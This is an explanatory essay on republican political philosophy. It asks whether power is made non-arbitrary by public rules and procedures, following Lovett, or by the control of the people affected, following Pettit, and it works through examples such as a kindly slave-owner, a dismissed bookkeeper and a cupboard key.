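# Democratic and procedural control of power: should the people affected or public rules hold the check?

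## Power over other people and why it needs a check

Domination, in political philosophy, means being subject to another's arbitrary power to interfere in one's choices, whether or not the other ever uses that power. Philosophers who define political freedom as the absence of domination call themselves republicans, or neo-republicans, after the Roman republic and its later admirers. The name has no link to any modern party. Quentin Skinner, a historian of political thought, recovered this idea of freedom from Roman and early modern writers. Philip Pettit, a philosopher at Princeton, has done more than anyone to turn it into a theory of what a state owes its citizens. Frank Lovett also defends the theory but disagrees with Pettit about what makes power arbitrary, and that disagreement affects who should hold the check.

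Pettit (2026) explains in *Domination and Subordination* that the vocabulary of domination comes from Roman slavery. *Dominatio* was the relationship that made a slave dependent on the will of a master, the *dominus*. Its opposite was the status of the *liber*, the free person, who could choose under the law's protection, regardless of what others wanted. On a more familiar view, which makes no reference to masters, people are free to the extent that nobody interferes with their choices. Isaiah Berlin gave this view its standard modern statement in his lecture "Two Concepts of Liberty."

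### The kindly owner and the lightly governed colony

Republicans use two old examples to argue against defining freedom as non-interference. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Republicanism* sets out both. In the first, the law lets a slave-owner treat his slaves more or less as he pleases, but he is good-natured and mostly leaves them alone. If freedom is non-interference, these slaves have a fair amount of it, and more than the slaves of a cruel owner. A slave who learns to stay on the owner's good side would also become freer, because he suffers less interference. He is certainly better off, but the owner's rights over him have not changed, and most people hesitate to say that flattery has made him freer. Frederick Douglass, who had escaped from slavery, wrote that "it was slavery—not its mere incidents—that I hated."

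The second example is a colony whose people have no political rights and whose imperial rulers, out of indifference or policy, hardly govern it. The colonists revolt and win. Their new government passes more laws and interferes more in daily life than the old one did. On the non-interference view, independence has made them less free. Joseph Priestley, by contrast, argued in 1769 that Britain's American colonists lived in servitude however small the tax, because a parliament that could compel them to pay one penny could by the same power "compel them to pay the last penny they have".

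These are appeals to intuition, and a stubborn defender of non-interference can accept the odd verdicts. But they do show that counting interferences measures how someone uses power and may miss the power itself. Pettit (2024) gives similar present-day cases in *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society*: a husband whose culture or law grants him powers that his wife lacks, and an employer who may fire staff at will. The employer may let staff speak freely at election time, but they speak by permission. Berlin had compared a free choice to a set of open doors; Pettit adds that open doors are worth little if a doorkeeper can shut any of them at his discretion.

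### Interference, domination and robustness

Someone interferes in a choice by removing, replacing or misrepresenting one of its options. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Domination* (2018) illustrates this with a bicycle. Someone who crushes my bicycle removes the option of riding it. Someone who slashes the tyre replaces that option with a worse one, riding after a repair. If I am easily cowed, someone who tells me that only idiots cycle misrepresents it. A penalty also replaces an option, since cycling and paying a fine is different from just cycling. Pettit also counts a credible threat to do any of these as interference. An ordinary reward does not count, because I can turn it down and do what I was going to do anyway.

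A person can dominate someone without ever interfering, because having the ability is enough. Lovett and Pettit (2019), in *Preserving Republican Freedom*, hold that a person is free to do something or not to the extent that no one else has an uncontrolled ability to interfere voluntarily in that choice. "No one else" covers individuals and organised groups but not storms or diseases, which have no will. "To the extent" makes domination a matter of degree. It is worse when the power-holder would lose little by interfering, and when the power comes from a lasting inequality, as an employer's may, rather than a chance opportunity, as a mugger's does. The victim need not know about the power. A woman who learns years later that a guardian could have blocked her marriage was still unfree at the time. The power-holder must know about it, since people cannot use at will a power they are unaware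 of having.

The kindly owner's slaves lack *robust* non-interference. For Lovett and Pettit, a protection is robust if it would hold even if the subject came to want something else, and also if the power-holder came to want the subject to choose differently. The flatterer's protection fails the first test, because it ends once he wants something that displeases the owner. The kindly owner's restraint fails the second, because it could end if he came to want his slaves to choose differently.

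No protection is total, so republicans need some idea of how much is enough. Under Pettit's "eyeball test", people have enough protection when they can look one another in the eye without good reason to fear or defer to anyone because of that person's power to interfere. He applies the test to the choices that matter most for living in a given society, such as speech, association, movement and work, and does not require protection against every trivial annoyance. Lovett and Pettit admit that the test is rough.

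### Why good character is not a check

A slave owner's kindness does not free his slaves, and neither does his solemn promise to stay kind, because he can stop restraining himself whenever he chooses. Republicans therefore look for checks outside the power-holder. They aim to limit the master's power, whereas the medieval and Renaissance advice books known as "mirrors for princes" tried to make rulers better people. Lovett has denied that self-regulation by the powerful can even reduce domination. Pettit allows one exception, an inner compulsion as disabling as a deep neurosis. This exception is consistent with the republican view because the power-holder does not control such a compulsion.

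A law against beating, enforced by independent courts, imposes a penalty that a violent man cannot waive by changing his mind, though it does not make the blow physically impossible. Social norms can have the same effect. Pettit thinks the prospect of ostracism may be enough to keep the rich from using some of the powers that money gives them.

Several critics find this too severe. Matthew Kramer describes a gentle giant who could overpower all his neighbours but never would, and Marilyn Friedman describes a devoted carer who could throw a patient down the stairs. Whether they dominate everyone near them depends largely on what "could" means. If it means bare physical possibility, domination is everywhere and the term is too broad to be useful. If it means what someone can do without risking punishment or censure, then giants and carers in a society with decent laws dominate far less than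 the objection supposes, though an unsupervised carer is a real cause for concern. The second reading seems better because it explains why laws against abuse in the home reduce domination there even though they leave the stronger spouse just as strong.

Ian Shapiro's example of a playground bully is harder to answer. The bully could beat up any of the smaller children but is known to beat only the black ones, and it sounds wrong to say that he dominates the white children just as much. A republican can reply that both groups live at his mercy and that the black children also suffer actual, racist violence, which is a further evil. This reply works only if domination is one political evil among others. Melvin Rogers makes a related point, drawing on nineteenth-century black American writers such as David Walker and Maria Stewart, who thought that ending racial domination required a change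 in white Americans' hearts as well as in their laws. That is a strong reason to think external checks are insufficient. Goodwill is still not a check, but it can affect whether checks work, because a law against beating protects nobody if juries refuse to convict.

### What "arbitrary" does not mean

Domination is subjection to *arbitrary* power, which for republicans means power that lacks the right kind of control. This is narrower than the ordinary sense of "arbitrary", which suggests caprice. Pettit now prefers "uncontrolled", for clarity, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the two words mean the same thing in his work.

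Arbitrary power can be predictable. A slave who has learned his owner's moods can predict them well and cope better as a result, but the owner still has arbitrary power over him. Discretionary power, in turn, is not always arbitrary. The United States Congress has given the Federal Reserve, the country's central bank, wide discretion over monetary policy. This does not reduce anyone's freedom as long as the bank remains answerable to a common understanding of the goals it serves and the means it may use. Discretion becomes domination when those who hold it are not answerable in this way.

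Finally, "arbitrary" here means "unchecked", not "unjust". If it meant "unjust", nobody could say who was free without first settling what justice requires, and a theory of freedom would have to become a theory of everything good. Pettit distinguishes an arbitrary power of interference from a power of arbitrary interference, which sounds like a power to do wrong, and only the first belongs in the definition of domination. One can still condemn domination under this definition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on domination counts injustice as part of the basic idea, but it also notes that plagiarism is always wrong even though one can define it, without mentioning wrongness, as passing off another's work as one's own.

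Some liberal critics doubt that republicans can define arbitrary power without moral judgement. Carter and Shnayderman (2018), in *The Impossibility of "Freedom as Independence"*, take "arbitrary" to mean that no institution forces the power-holder to track the interests of the people interfered with. They argue that because one person's interests often conflict with the community's, someone must make a moral judgement about which interests deserve to count. This is a good objection to definitions based on interests, but it is weaker against a definition based only on whether a control exists and who holds it.

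### Private power and state power

The owner, the husband and the employer are private parties, and the colony's ruler is a state. Roman writers called domination by private parties *dominium* and domination by the state *imperium*. Pettit calls the first horizontal and the second vertical. Organised bodies can hold either kind of power. He imagines that lifeguards with unlimited power to decide who is fit to swim at a public beach would dominate the bathers; a local council free to discriminate against one neighbourhood would dominate the people who live there.

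The distinction matters because the usual remedy for private domination is a state with laws, courts and police, and a state strong enough to restrain every employer and husband is strong enough to dominate them all. Pettit calls this the age-old question of who will guard people against their guardian. Abolishing the state would put people back at the mercy of their stronger neighbours, so the state has to keep its power, and something has to control that power.

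### Is this only secure non-interference?

Many liberals reply that the republicans have discovered nothing new. William Paley argued in 1785, as Robert Goodin, Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer have more recently, that people who want non-domination want to be *secure* from interference, which the older view can account for. Goodin and Frank Jackson, quoted in *Freedom and Actual Interference* (Goldwater 2020), imagine a city that forbids white houses. The rule limits the owners' freedom well before anyone enforces it, and on their account it does so in proportion to the likelihood of enforcement. Carter and Kramer add that freedom depends on which actions a person can perform in combination. The flattering slave cannot both speak his mind and be left in peace. Liberals can therefore count him as less free than a citizen who can do both, without appealing to domination.

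Pettit replies that it matters how people come by their security. Suppose a slave's kindly owner has a 1 in 100 chance of turning hostile this year, and nothing would stop him if he did. Suppose a worker's employer has a 1 in 2 chance of turning hostile, but the law would stop 98 in 100 employers who did. The chance of interference is 1 in 100 in both cases. If only that chance matters, the slave and the worker are equally free in this respect. Lovett and Pettit want protections to lower the chance of interference if there is ill will, however unlikely the ill will may be. By that measure, the slave has no protection and the worker has a great deal.

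Carter and Shnayderman object that if a bare possibility of interference destroys freedom, nobody has ever been free, because someone might always seize the state and gain absolute power over everyone in it. Pettit replies by distinguishing what is possible *for* an existing agent from what might come about. A slave's owner can interfere now if he chooses, whereas a future tyrant does not yet exist, and the danger that one may arise is worth worrying about only in proportion to its probability. This seems right, and it leaves the liberal and republican sides closer than their rhetoric suggests. In *How are Power and Unfreedom Related?*, Carter (2008) allows that the two sides' definitions may yield equivalent judgements about freedom, either because one phenomenon reduces to the other or because the two go together in fact. Goldwater would give the liberals more, on the grounds that being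 a slave already is actual interference, just as a prison wall interferes with a prisoner who sits still.

The case for a check holds whichever side has the better definition of freedom. Even Kramer, a critic of the republicans, holds that the best way to make oppression unlikely is usually to stop people from accumulating oppressive powers. The republicans have the stronger argument about what to inspect, because we cannot tell from a long record of good behaviour whether anything would restrain a power-holder who stopped behaving well.

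### Controlled by whom?

Republicans agree that the control must be robust and must come from outside the power-holder, but they disagree about what kind of control is enough. Lovett defends the procedural view, on which power is non-arbitrary to the extent that effective and publicly known rules, procedures or goals reliably constrain it. Pettit defends the democratic view, on which power is non-arbitrary to the extent that the people subject to it control it, directly or indirectly. A third, interest-tracking view requires only that power be forced to serve those people's interests, no matter who or what forces it.

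## Control by laws, norms and institutions

In his procedural view, Lovett assesses a power by how firmly known rules bind it, regardless of who made them. He set out the view in *A General Theory of Domination and Justice* (2010), defended it against Pettit in *What counts as arbitrary power?* (2012) and revised it in *The Well-Ordered Republic* (2022). In the 2010 version, one person dominates another when three conditions all hold. First, they stand in a social relationship, meaning that the best action for one of them depends on how the other is likely to respond. Second, the weaker party depends on the relationship, because they would lose a lot by leaving it. Third, the stronger party's power is arbitrary.

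Cotton, in *Lovett's Conception of Non-Domination and Its Implications for Distributive Justice*, illustrates these conditions with paid work. An employee who wants overtime, or wants to argue with a decision, has to consider how the boss will react, so the two are in a social relationship. The buyer and seller of a newspaper at a busy station are not, because neither rudeness nor flattery will change the price. An employee with a private fortune can afford to quit, so her boss does not dominate her even if she has to be tactful with him. If an employee needs the job, whether the boss dominates her depends on whether his power is arbitrary.

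### An employer's power to dismiss

Lovett, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, defines power as arbitrary unless it is "reliably constrained by effective rules, procedures, or goals" that are common knowledge among everyone concerned. Each part of the definition excludes a different kind of failed check.

Suppose a bookkeeper needs her job, and no rule of any kind stops her employer from dismissing her without notice or reason. He has never threatened her, but she has seen him dismiss others, so she does what he tells her.

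Now the employer publishes a list of grounds for dismissal: theft, repeated lateness, serious negligence and the closure of a post. Everyone on the staff reads it and knows that the others have too, so the rule is common knowledge. A confidential instruction might restrain managers just as well, but the bookkeeper would still defer to them as before, and nobody outside management could tell when a manager broke it. If she knew the rule but doubted that her colleagues did, she could not count on them to back her when she pointed out a breach.

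The published list is not yet an effective check, because the employer decides whether she has been negligent and can call anything negligence. It still has some effect, because he now needs a pretext, and if it is transparent he may lose the trust of the staff he wants to keep.

A law then gives her the right to take her case to an independent tribunal, which can order the firm to reinstate her or to pay enough compensation to hurt it financially, so someone other than the employer now applies the rule. To be reliable as well, the tribunal must apply the rule in case after case, hear her before her savings run out, charge a fee she can afford, and treat like cases alike. If it upheld only half the complaints that were plainly justified, the employer could reasonably risk breaking the rule.

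Finally, the check has to be resilient. Lovett writes in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on republicanism that constraints count as reliable and effective only if they would hold over a wide range of possible changes in circumstances. The tribunal's orders might work only because this employer dislikes bad publicity, or only while labour is scarce and firms have little wish to dismiss anyone. An owner who cared less about publicity, or a recession, would then expose the bookkeeper again. Lovett does not say exactly how wide the range must be, but it could hardly be unlimited, since no tribunal would survive a civil war.

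### When a law actually rules

The political theorist Christian List (2005) states this requirement formally in *Republican Freedom and the Rule of Law*, using possible worlds, the different ways in which things might go. Let P be the proposition that nobody steals. A law against theft is expressed as OP, which means that P is true in every world that the law permits. This is only a prescription, and passing it does not by itself stop theft. The law *rules* when □P also holds, which means that P is true in every world that the society's institutions leave socially possible. On a street with many thefts, OP holds but □P does not. If regular police patrols then catch every thief in the act, they make □P hold too. The more changes of circumstance P would survive, the more robustly the law rules.

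Putting the published grounds for dismissal into law obliges the bookkeeper's firm to dismiss people only on those grounds. She also needs the tribunal to come close to a guarantee that the firm will comply. The guarantee is still incomplete, because some employers will break the rule and some employees will never complain.

List describes what any rule must do to protect someone. He deliberately leaves aside what makes interference arbitrary, so his analysis is not a version of the procedural view, and Pettit could accept all of it. Lovett goes further and holds that a rule that meets those requirements is enough to make power non-arbitrary, whoever made it.

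Choosing robust protection can also mean accepting fewer choices, as List illustrates by comparing two countries. In one, a well-disposed dictator gives his subjects many resources and choices, but they hold none of them by right. The other is a poor republic whose citizens have fewer choices, all guaranteed by a constitution that rules in List's sense. Republicans must prefer the republic. The choice is less comfortable when it concerns the poorest members of a single society, who might receive more from a flourishing culture of charity than from a welfare state, though only the welfare state would give them an entitlement.

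List makes the problem precise by adapting a theorem of the economist Amartya Sen. Suppose a constitution guarantees that one person, Ann, has the last word between options x and y, and that another, Ben, has the last word between v and w. It also guarantees that when everyone prefers one option to another, society ranks the preferred option higher. No constitution can keep all these guarantees for every combination of preferences. Suppose Ann ranks w first, then x, y and v, while Ben ranks y first, then v, w and x. Ann's guarantee puts x above y, and Ben's puts v above w. Because both prefer y to v and w to x, society must rank those pairs the same way. The result is a circle, with x above y, y above v, v above w and w above x. The conflict disappears if people never have preferences like these, but it is hard to see how institutions could ensure that. List infers that republicans who insist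 on maximal robustness may have very few freedoms left to guarantee. That seems a good reason to seek the firmest protection for a limited set of important choices and accept weaker protection elsewhere.

### Social norms, goals and degrees of domination

The procedural view starts from the traditional ideal of the rule of law. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Rule of Law*, the formal side of that ideal requires norms that are general, clear, public, stable and prospective, meaning that they apply only to future conduct. The procedural side concerns how officials administer the norms, and requires courts and an independent judiciary. Lovett says that freedom, as he understands it, is roughly the rule of law in a considerably extended sense.

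He extends it to social norms, which Cotton lists alongside legal ones among the constraints that count. If nobody in a trade will work for an employer who has dismissed someone unfairly, that norm limits the power to dismiss even without a statute. The norm has to meet the same conditions as a statute, including reliability, which norms often lack. A boycott may protect a popular colleague but not an unpopular one.

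Lovett also counts limits on a power-holder's goals. A law can fix the end and leave the power-holder free to choose the means, as the United States Congress does with its central bank. Cotton finds limits on both means and ends in ordinary employment. The labour contract and workplace regulations restrict how an employer may use his staff, while the need to make a profit restricts, to some degree, what he can use them for. A slave-owner can direct his slaves to any end, including the satisfaction of his own cruelty, even if the law forbids him certain punishments.

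The profit motive is a doubtful example of a protective goal. It has less force in a firm with no competitors, and it may give an employer a reason to dismiss the person who organises the union. A goal can tightly constrain an employer without protecting the staff. Goals also differ in how much they rule out. "Dismiss people only for the good of the firm" permits almost anything, whereas "cut the wage bill by a tenth, and dismiss the longest-serving staff last" rules out a great deal. When officials or managers cite the goal they serve, it helps to ask what conduct would plainly fail it.

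Domination comes in degrees because constraints can be tighter or looser. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on domination gives the example of a society that adopts a well-known and reliably enforced rule under which one man may no longer whip another but may still put him in the stocks. The victim is still at the other man's mercy, though less than before. The bookkeeper's position likewise improves when the firm publishes its grounds, and much more when she can go to the tribunal.

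In the 2010 version of Lovett's theory, domination also depends on how hard it is to leave, so Lovett argues for an unconditional basic income that would let anyone quit a dominating boss. Cotton objects that workers in a perfectly competitive labour market would lose nothing by resigning, so under this theory there would be no domination there, however harshly employers behaved. Cotton also argues that if the aim is to minimise domination, a ban on contracts that leave workers at an employer's mercy would seem to work as well as a basic income, although the two policies distribute work and money very differently. Cotton concludes that we need other values, especially equality, to choose between them.

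This objection is strong against the 2010 book, which identifies justice with minimising domination, but weaker against the definition of domination, which need not settle every question about work. Lovett seems to have since given non-domination less weight. In a review of *The Well-Ordered Republic*, MacGilvray (2023) cites passages where Lovett allows other goods to outweigh non-domination, as in parenting, and concedes that markets might be worth having even if they inherently involve some domination.

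### From rules to public constraints

By 2022 Lovett had changed his definition of domination. Effert (2024), in another review of *The Well-Ordered Republic*, reports that Lovett now holds that someone dominates my choice to the extent that they have an uncontrolled ability to frustrate it intentionally. Like Pettit, he now avoids the word "arbitrary", partly because it draws attention to how people use power when the concern is with what they could do. He has also dropped the requirement that the dominating party be more powerful. The political theorist Andreas Schmidt persuaded him with the case of two equally fast gunslingers in a lawless place, each able to kill the other. The 2010 definition implied that neither dominates the other, but under the 2022 definition both do.

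Lovett's account of what counts as a check has also become broader. The earlier book required effective rules, procedures or goals, while the later one says that "any sort of public constraint" on people's ability to frustrate one another's choices might be suitable. A workforce's well-known readiness to strike over an unfair dismissal would seem to qualify, although it is hard to describe as a rule or a procedure. If so, the people who need a check may hold it themselves. The strike threat would still count because it restrains the employer, and for Lovett it makes no difference in principle whether the restraint comes from the staff or from an inspector they never chose.

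A standard this broad needs a test for when a constraint is adequate. Lovett proposes the ignorability test, which he developed with the political scientist Sean Ingham. The types of people who might hold a given power range from the indifferent to the thoroughly malicious, and some would find it worthwhile to interfere despite the constraint. The constraint is adequate when everyone can ignore the possibility that they are dealing with one of those types.

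Effert gives Lovett's own example. Where husbands decide whether their wives may take paid work, a firm considering a married woman for a job has to find out what her husband is like. Where women decide for themselves, some husbands may still want to stop their wives from working, but firms no longer need to consider this. The same test applies to dismissal. If the bookkeeper's employer can dismiss her at will, a prospective landlord has reason to ask whether she gets on with her boss. If she can challenge a dismissal at a working tribunal, the landlord doesn't need to consider her boss's temper.

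Effert notes that the test is contested and that Lovett treats it as an indicator of adequate control, not a definition. The test improves on the earlier talk of resilience because it uses evidence of what third parties do, which an observer can check, and because it explains why a penalty may be enough even though it makes nothing physically impossible. Its weakness is that people can ignore a danger out of ignorance or resignation. The landlord's lack of interest in her boss is good evidence only if the landlord knows how dismissal works.

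### The case for looking only at constraints

Pettit agrees that checks must be robust, so Lovett needs a further argument to show that robust public constraints are enough. He offers several.

One argument starts from the premise that we should be able to tell who dominates whom before settling what the common good is. Definitions of domination based on interests fail this requirement because, as Carter and Shnayderman object, somebody first has to say which interests count. A definition based on constraints meets it, because an inspector does not have to judge whether the dismissal law is wise to find out whether the tribunal reinstates people. People also disagree about the common good, so some will experience any power exercised in its name as the imposition of someone else's will.

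This argument works well against the interest-tracking view. It is weaker against Pettit's, because an inspector could also check who controls a power. Lovett's side can reply that hardly any individual citizen controls a modern state in a meaningful sense, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, and that a democratic theory that settles for a *fair* share of control has brought a moral idea back into the definition.

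Another argument starts from the rule that allows the stocks and forbids the whip. Nobody consulted the victims about this rule, but they are less at the mercy of their tormentors because a tormentor's own opinion no longer settles what he may do to them. So people can become less dominated without gaining any control. The premises are hard to deny, and history offers many reforms of this kind. The argument shows that rules imposed from above can reduce domination, but it leaves open whether they could end it, since whoever banned the whip may be able to bring it back. Lovett tries to show that they could by imagining a ruling group that agrees to codify its own privileges. His critics answer that a strictly enforced apartheid would still be domination.

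The remaining argument is about whether democracy reduces domination. If non-arbitrary power simply means power that the people subject to it control, then democracy reduces domination by definition, at least in any system that deserves to be called democratic. Lovett thinks the claim might be false. Perhaps democracy does reduce domination more than any other system, but he thinks we should learn this from argument and evidence, and he is surely right about method. His opponents can reply that their definition also leaves something to find out, namely whether elections, parties and courts of appeal really give people control. Lovett's procedural definition also lets us compare democratic and undemocratic checks by the same measure. A labour inspectorate that answers to a minister and a works council that the staff elect might both restrain the bookkeeper's employer, and one could study which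 does it better.

### The discretion that rules leave behind

No set of rules covers every case. A law may permit dismissal for serious negligence, but a tribunal still has to decide whether a bookkeeper who missed an error during a week of night shifts was seriously negligent. Lovett accepts in his entry on republicanism that courts, agencies and civil servants will keep some discretion, however carefully people draft the rules. If arbitrary power is power that rules do not bind, the institutions meant to remove it seem to retain some of it.

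More detailed rules are an obvious remedy for discretion, but they can also restrict people's choices. Critics of republicanism such as Charles Larmore and Steven Wall imagine a community that regulates every detail of life in strict accordance with public rules. Nobody there would hold much arbitrary power, but people would have little choice about how to live. Lovett answers that we value non-interference as well as non-domination, though he adds that republicans have not settled how the two fit together. A society may therefore reasonably leave some gaps in its rules, but it then has to deal with the resulting discretion in other ways.

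A law can sometimes remove the need for a decision. One of Pettit's examples of domination is a welfare claimant who depends on a counter clerk's whim for her children's meal vouchers. An unconditional basic income would leave the clerk with nothing to decide, which gives republicans a reason to support it besides the help it offers people who want to quit their jobs. But an unconditional payment cannot respond to unusual need. Removing the decision would not work for a tribunal judging negligence, because whether someone was negligent depends on the details of what she did.

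Where judgement is unavoidable, rules can still govern how people exercise it. Lovett, in *A Republican Theory of Adjudication*, proposes assessing theories of how judges should decide cases partly by how far they promote freedom from domination. A settled method of interpretation would limit a judge even where the statute doesn't settle the case, so long as other lawyers can see when she departs from it. Goals can limit agencies in the same way, but someone has to enforce them. An agency that is free to interpret its own goal has much the same freedom as the employer who decides for himself what negligence means.

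Lovett then turns to democracy, writing that the standard republican remedy for discretion is to let citizens contest official decisions, so that officials have to answer to a public understanding of the ends they serve and the means they may use. Decision-makers must give reasons, and citizens must have impartial bodies to which they can take objections. This is consistent with the procedural view, since contestation is itself a procedure and is justified because it binds officials. But it is still a large concession, because the view began by leaving open who holds the check and now relies on the people affected to notice when an official goes wrong, since they are usually the first to know.

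### Who makes the rules

The bookkeeper's employer wrote the first list of grounds, and he could have added "insolence" to it on the morning he wanted to dismiss her. A rule does not bind someone who can rewrite it at will. The tribunal solves this problem within the firm because it applies a law that the employer cannot change. But a legislature can change that law, so the problem returns on a larger scale. Lovett writes that rules which change every day are "no better than having no rules at all".

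The rule of law provides part of an answer because it requires stable and prospective norms. A constitution might require several months' notice of any change to the dismissal law and forbid applying changes to past conduct. That would stop a government from turning the bookkeeper's last mistake into a new ground for dismissal. Yet someone can amend the constitution too, and adding further layers of rules only moves the problem to a higher level.

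According to Effert, Lovett also suggests that a society's background political culture keeps some kinds of legislation out of consideration altogether. In a country where no party would think of making child labour legal again, children can ignore the legislature's power to do so. This fits the ignorability test, but the reply has limits. If one of the main parties has promised to abolish employment tribunals, a bank considering the bookkeeper for a twenty-year loan has to take the next election into account. Effert objects that if law needs the support of a favourable culture, it offers the least protection to people whom the culture holds in contempt. Historians of black and labour republicanism have stressed the same danger.

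Lovett calls the making and changing of law the most vexed problem in republican theory. Pettit holds that under properly equal democratic control the state need not dominate its citizens. Ingham and Lovett (2022) disagree in *Domination and democratic legislation*, arguing that creating a legislature always creates a new site of domination, even if the legislature is perfectly democratic. Their reason is that legislation can frustrate people's choices, a majority can change the law, and anyone may be in the minority.

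They do not conclude that a society should manage without a legislature. As Effert explains, Lovett thinks that under suitable conditions, above all inclusive participation, new laws can reduce other kinds of domination enough to make up for the domination that comes with the power to pass them. For example, a dismissal law written for factory workers may not protect agency workers until the legislature amends it. Ingham and Lovett then prove, in a simple model of legislative authority, that democratic procedures minimise how much citizens are dominated, provided that everyone must be equally free. This condition matters because a citizen with a personal veto over legislation would be less exposed to new laws than her neighbours, and a dictator could repeal the laws protecting everyone else whenever he chose.

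This is the kind of argument for democracy that Lovett asked for in 2010. It supports democracy as the best means to an end that he can describe without mentioning democracy. His 2022 book counts popular control among the three main principles of republicanism, together with non-domination and the rule of law, which he calls the empire of law. He therefore recommends many of the same institutions as Pettit but claims less for them, because he thinks a citizen who loses a fair vote has still been subject to the power of the majority that outvoted her.

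A proof within a simple model cannot show that real legislatures behave as the model requires, and it depends on equal freedom being the right condition to impose. Lovett's *A Republic of Law* (2016) defended the rule of law as valuable for its own sake and already linked it to people's ability to regard one another as free citizens, with no one the master of anyone else. The most recent criticism from the other side, *Freedom in the well-ordered republic* (2025), praises Lovett's account but finds it too narrowly concerned with free choices, and argues that citizens must also count equally as free persons in relation to their government. For example, a tribunal can make the bookkeeper's job secure without giving her any say in the law it applies.

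## Control by the people the power affects

The first version of Pettit's democratic view, in *Republicanism* (1997), required public decisions to track the interests and ideas of the people they affect. This sounds like the interest-tracking view, and Samuel Arnold and John Harris still think it is his best version. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on domination, Pettit meant interests that people avow or are ready to avow, not interests as an expert might define them, and he thought we could find out whether a power was arbitrary only through public discussion in which people speak for themselves. By the time of *On the People's Terms* (2012), he had put control at the centre of the definition.

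### Andrea, Bob and the cupboard key

In an example of Pettit's, retold in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Andrea gives Bob the key to her alcohol cupboard and tells him to return it only on twenty-four hours' notice, however hard she pleads. One evening she asks for the key because she wants a drink, and Bob refuses. He has taken away an option, and she may be furious, but he does not dominate her because he is carrying out her instructions. Pettit assumes more generally that an obstacle makes a choice unfree only if it is independent of the chooser's will, and Bob's refusal depends on Andrea's.

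Small changes to the story can affect whether Andrea still has control. If Bob decides that a day is too short and insists on a week, the cupboard is just as firmly locked, but the length of Andrea's wait now depends on what Bob thinks is good for her. If she had instead told him never to return the key, whatever she said in later years, she would have set the terms but could no longer change them. It is doubtful that her instruction would still count as her control decades later.

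Suppose Bob keeps to the twenty-four hours only because he values Andrea's friendship. If they fell out, he could keep the key without consequence. Andrea would be in much the same position as the slave with the kindly owner. She needs something to fall back on, such as a locksmith and the legal right to call one. So even in this simple case, her control depends partly on rules she did not make, here the law of property. The democratic view can accept this, but it still needs the reliable enforcement that Lovett insists on.

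### Information, consultation, influence and control

People with power often offer the people under it less than control and call it a say. Bob *informs* Andrea if he tells her that he will keep the key until Friday, and why, so that she can plan around it. He *consults* her if he asks for her opinion before he picks the day, but he may then ignore it. She has *influence* if what she says affects what he does.

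Influence can be worthless to the person who has it. If Bob is so contrary that he adds another day every time Andrea pleads with him, she affects his decisions, but never in a direction she wants. She has *control* only if her influence gives his decisions a direction she accepts. An employer who surveys the staff about moving the office, reads every reply and then moves as planned has consulted them without giving them influence. If the replies lead the employer to choose a different building that the staff like no better, they have had influence but not control.

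*On the People's Terms* sets several conditions on this influence when a whole people exercises it. Everyone must have equal access to it. It must be unconditioned, meaning that it continues even when officials no longer want to listen. It must also be effective and give the state a direction that is equally acceptable to all. Pettit pairs these conditions with institutions. Individuals each have access if they can contest decisions. The public's influence does not depend on its rulers' goodwill if the public is ready to resist. The channels of influence work properly only if they are shielded from private lobbies and from the distortions of electoral pressure.

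Control does not have to be constantly active. Pettit calls it "standby" control when someone could step in whenever they wanted to, as the kindly slave-owner could. He applies the same idea to the remedy, arguing that a public that could stop its government has some control over it even on days when nobody protests. The idea is easy to abuse, because people who have given up on politics look much like people who are content with it, so a quiet public is poor evidence of standby control. An occasion when people objected and the government had to give way would be better evidence.

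### Why a good guardian is not enough

Suppose Andrea never gave Bob the key. He is her doctor as well as her friend, he has seen her blood tests, and he takes the key because he can tell she is drinking too much. Six months later she is healthier and grateful. He has served her interests, perhaps better than she would have. On the democratic view he still dominated her for those six months, because his judgement settled whether she could open her own cupboard. If he had judged differently, she could have done nothing about it. Her gratitude suggests that his decision turned out well, and it may even excuse him, but it gave her no control over what he decided.

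Pettit (2019), in *The Control Theory of Legitimacy*, applies the same reasoning to states. He calls a state legitimate if it exercises its monopoly of power over its citizens in a morally justified way. Drawing on the republican tradition, he argues that this requires the state not to impose an independent will on its citizens. He rejects two other justifications, the benefits the state brings and the merit of its rulers, even if those rulers are expert and equally responsive to every citizen.

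*On Rainer Forst's Kantian Republicanism* (2024) gives his reason most clearly. Laws can protect citizens from one another very well, but if an elite maintains those laws and could withdraw them, the protection lasts only as long as the elite stays benevolent.

None of this forbids a doctor to treat an unconscious patient, or parents to put a child to bed. Pettit limits his theory of legitimacy to adult, able-minded and more or less permanent residents, and deliberately sets aside how a state should treat everyone else. That limit is reasonable, but a paternalist who cannot override a competent adult has a motive to declare the adult incompetent, so people at risk of being declared incompetent also need a way to contest that decision.

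### From one person to a state

Andrea chose to hand over the key to Bob, whereas hardly anyone has chosen to live under a state, and people who emigrate only move from one state to another. Pettit replies that no state is responsible for this. History divided the world into states, and a government that tried to dissolve its own would only leave the people and territory to its neighbours. He concludes that a state does not dominate people merely by existing, although it can dominate them by how it makes and imposes its laws. He also does not look for each citizen's consent, because they would be consenting to something they could not avoid.

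The other difference is that Andrea gives one set of instructions, whereas citizens want incompatible things. If every citizen had Andrea's kind of control, each could veto any law. Pettit therefore settles for equally shared control, under which the state can coerce people without dominating them. He argues that the shares must be equal because citizens with a smaller share would be at the mercy of those with a larger one. Whether millions of people can share control of anything is a separate and hard question.

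Elections provide part of this control. Pettit values them because they remind people that officials are their servants, and because anyone who sincerely takes part has a stake in free speech, free association and reliable information. He does not defend them as a way of finding the best people for office, which he thinks they do moderately well and sometimes very badly. He would appoint, rather than elect, judges, statisticians, election supervisors and the people who set interest rates, because each has a specific brief and a need to please voters could draw them away from it. The rules for these appointees would make them explain themselves.

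A person can have a vote and still have no control over the government. John Danaher, who summarised Pettit's model for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, describes the problem of the "sticky minority", a group that the majority repeatedly outvotes. Members of an ethnic or religious minority, for example, may have votes that count equally but never affect what the government does.

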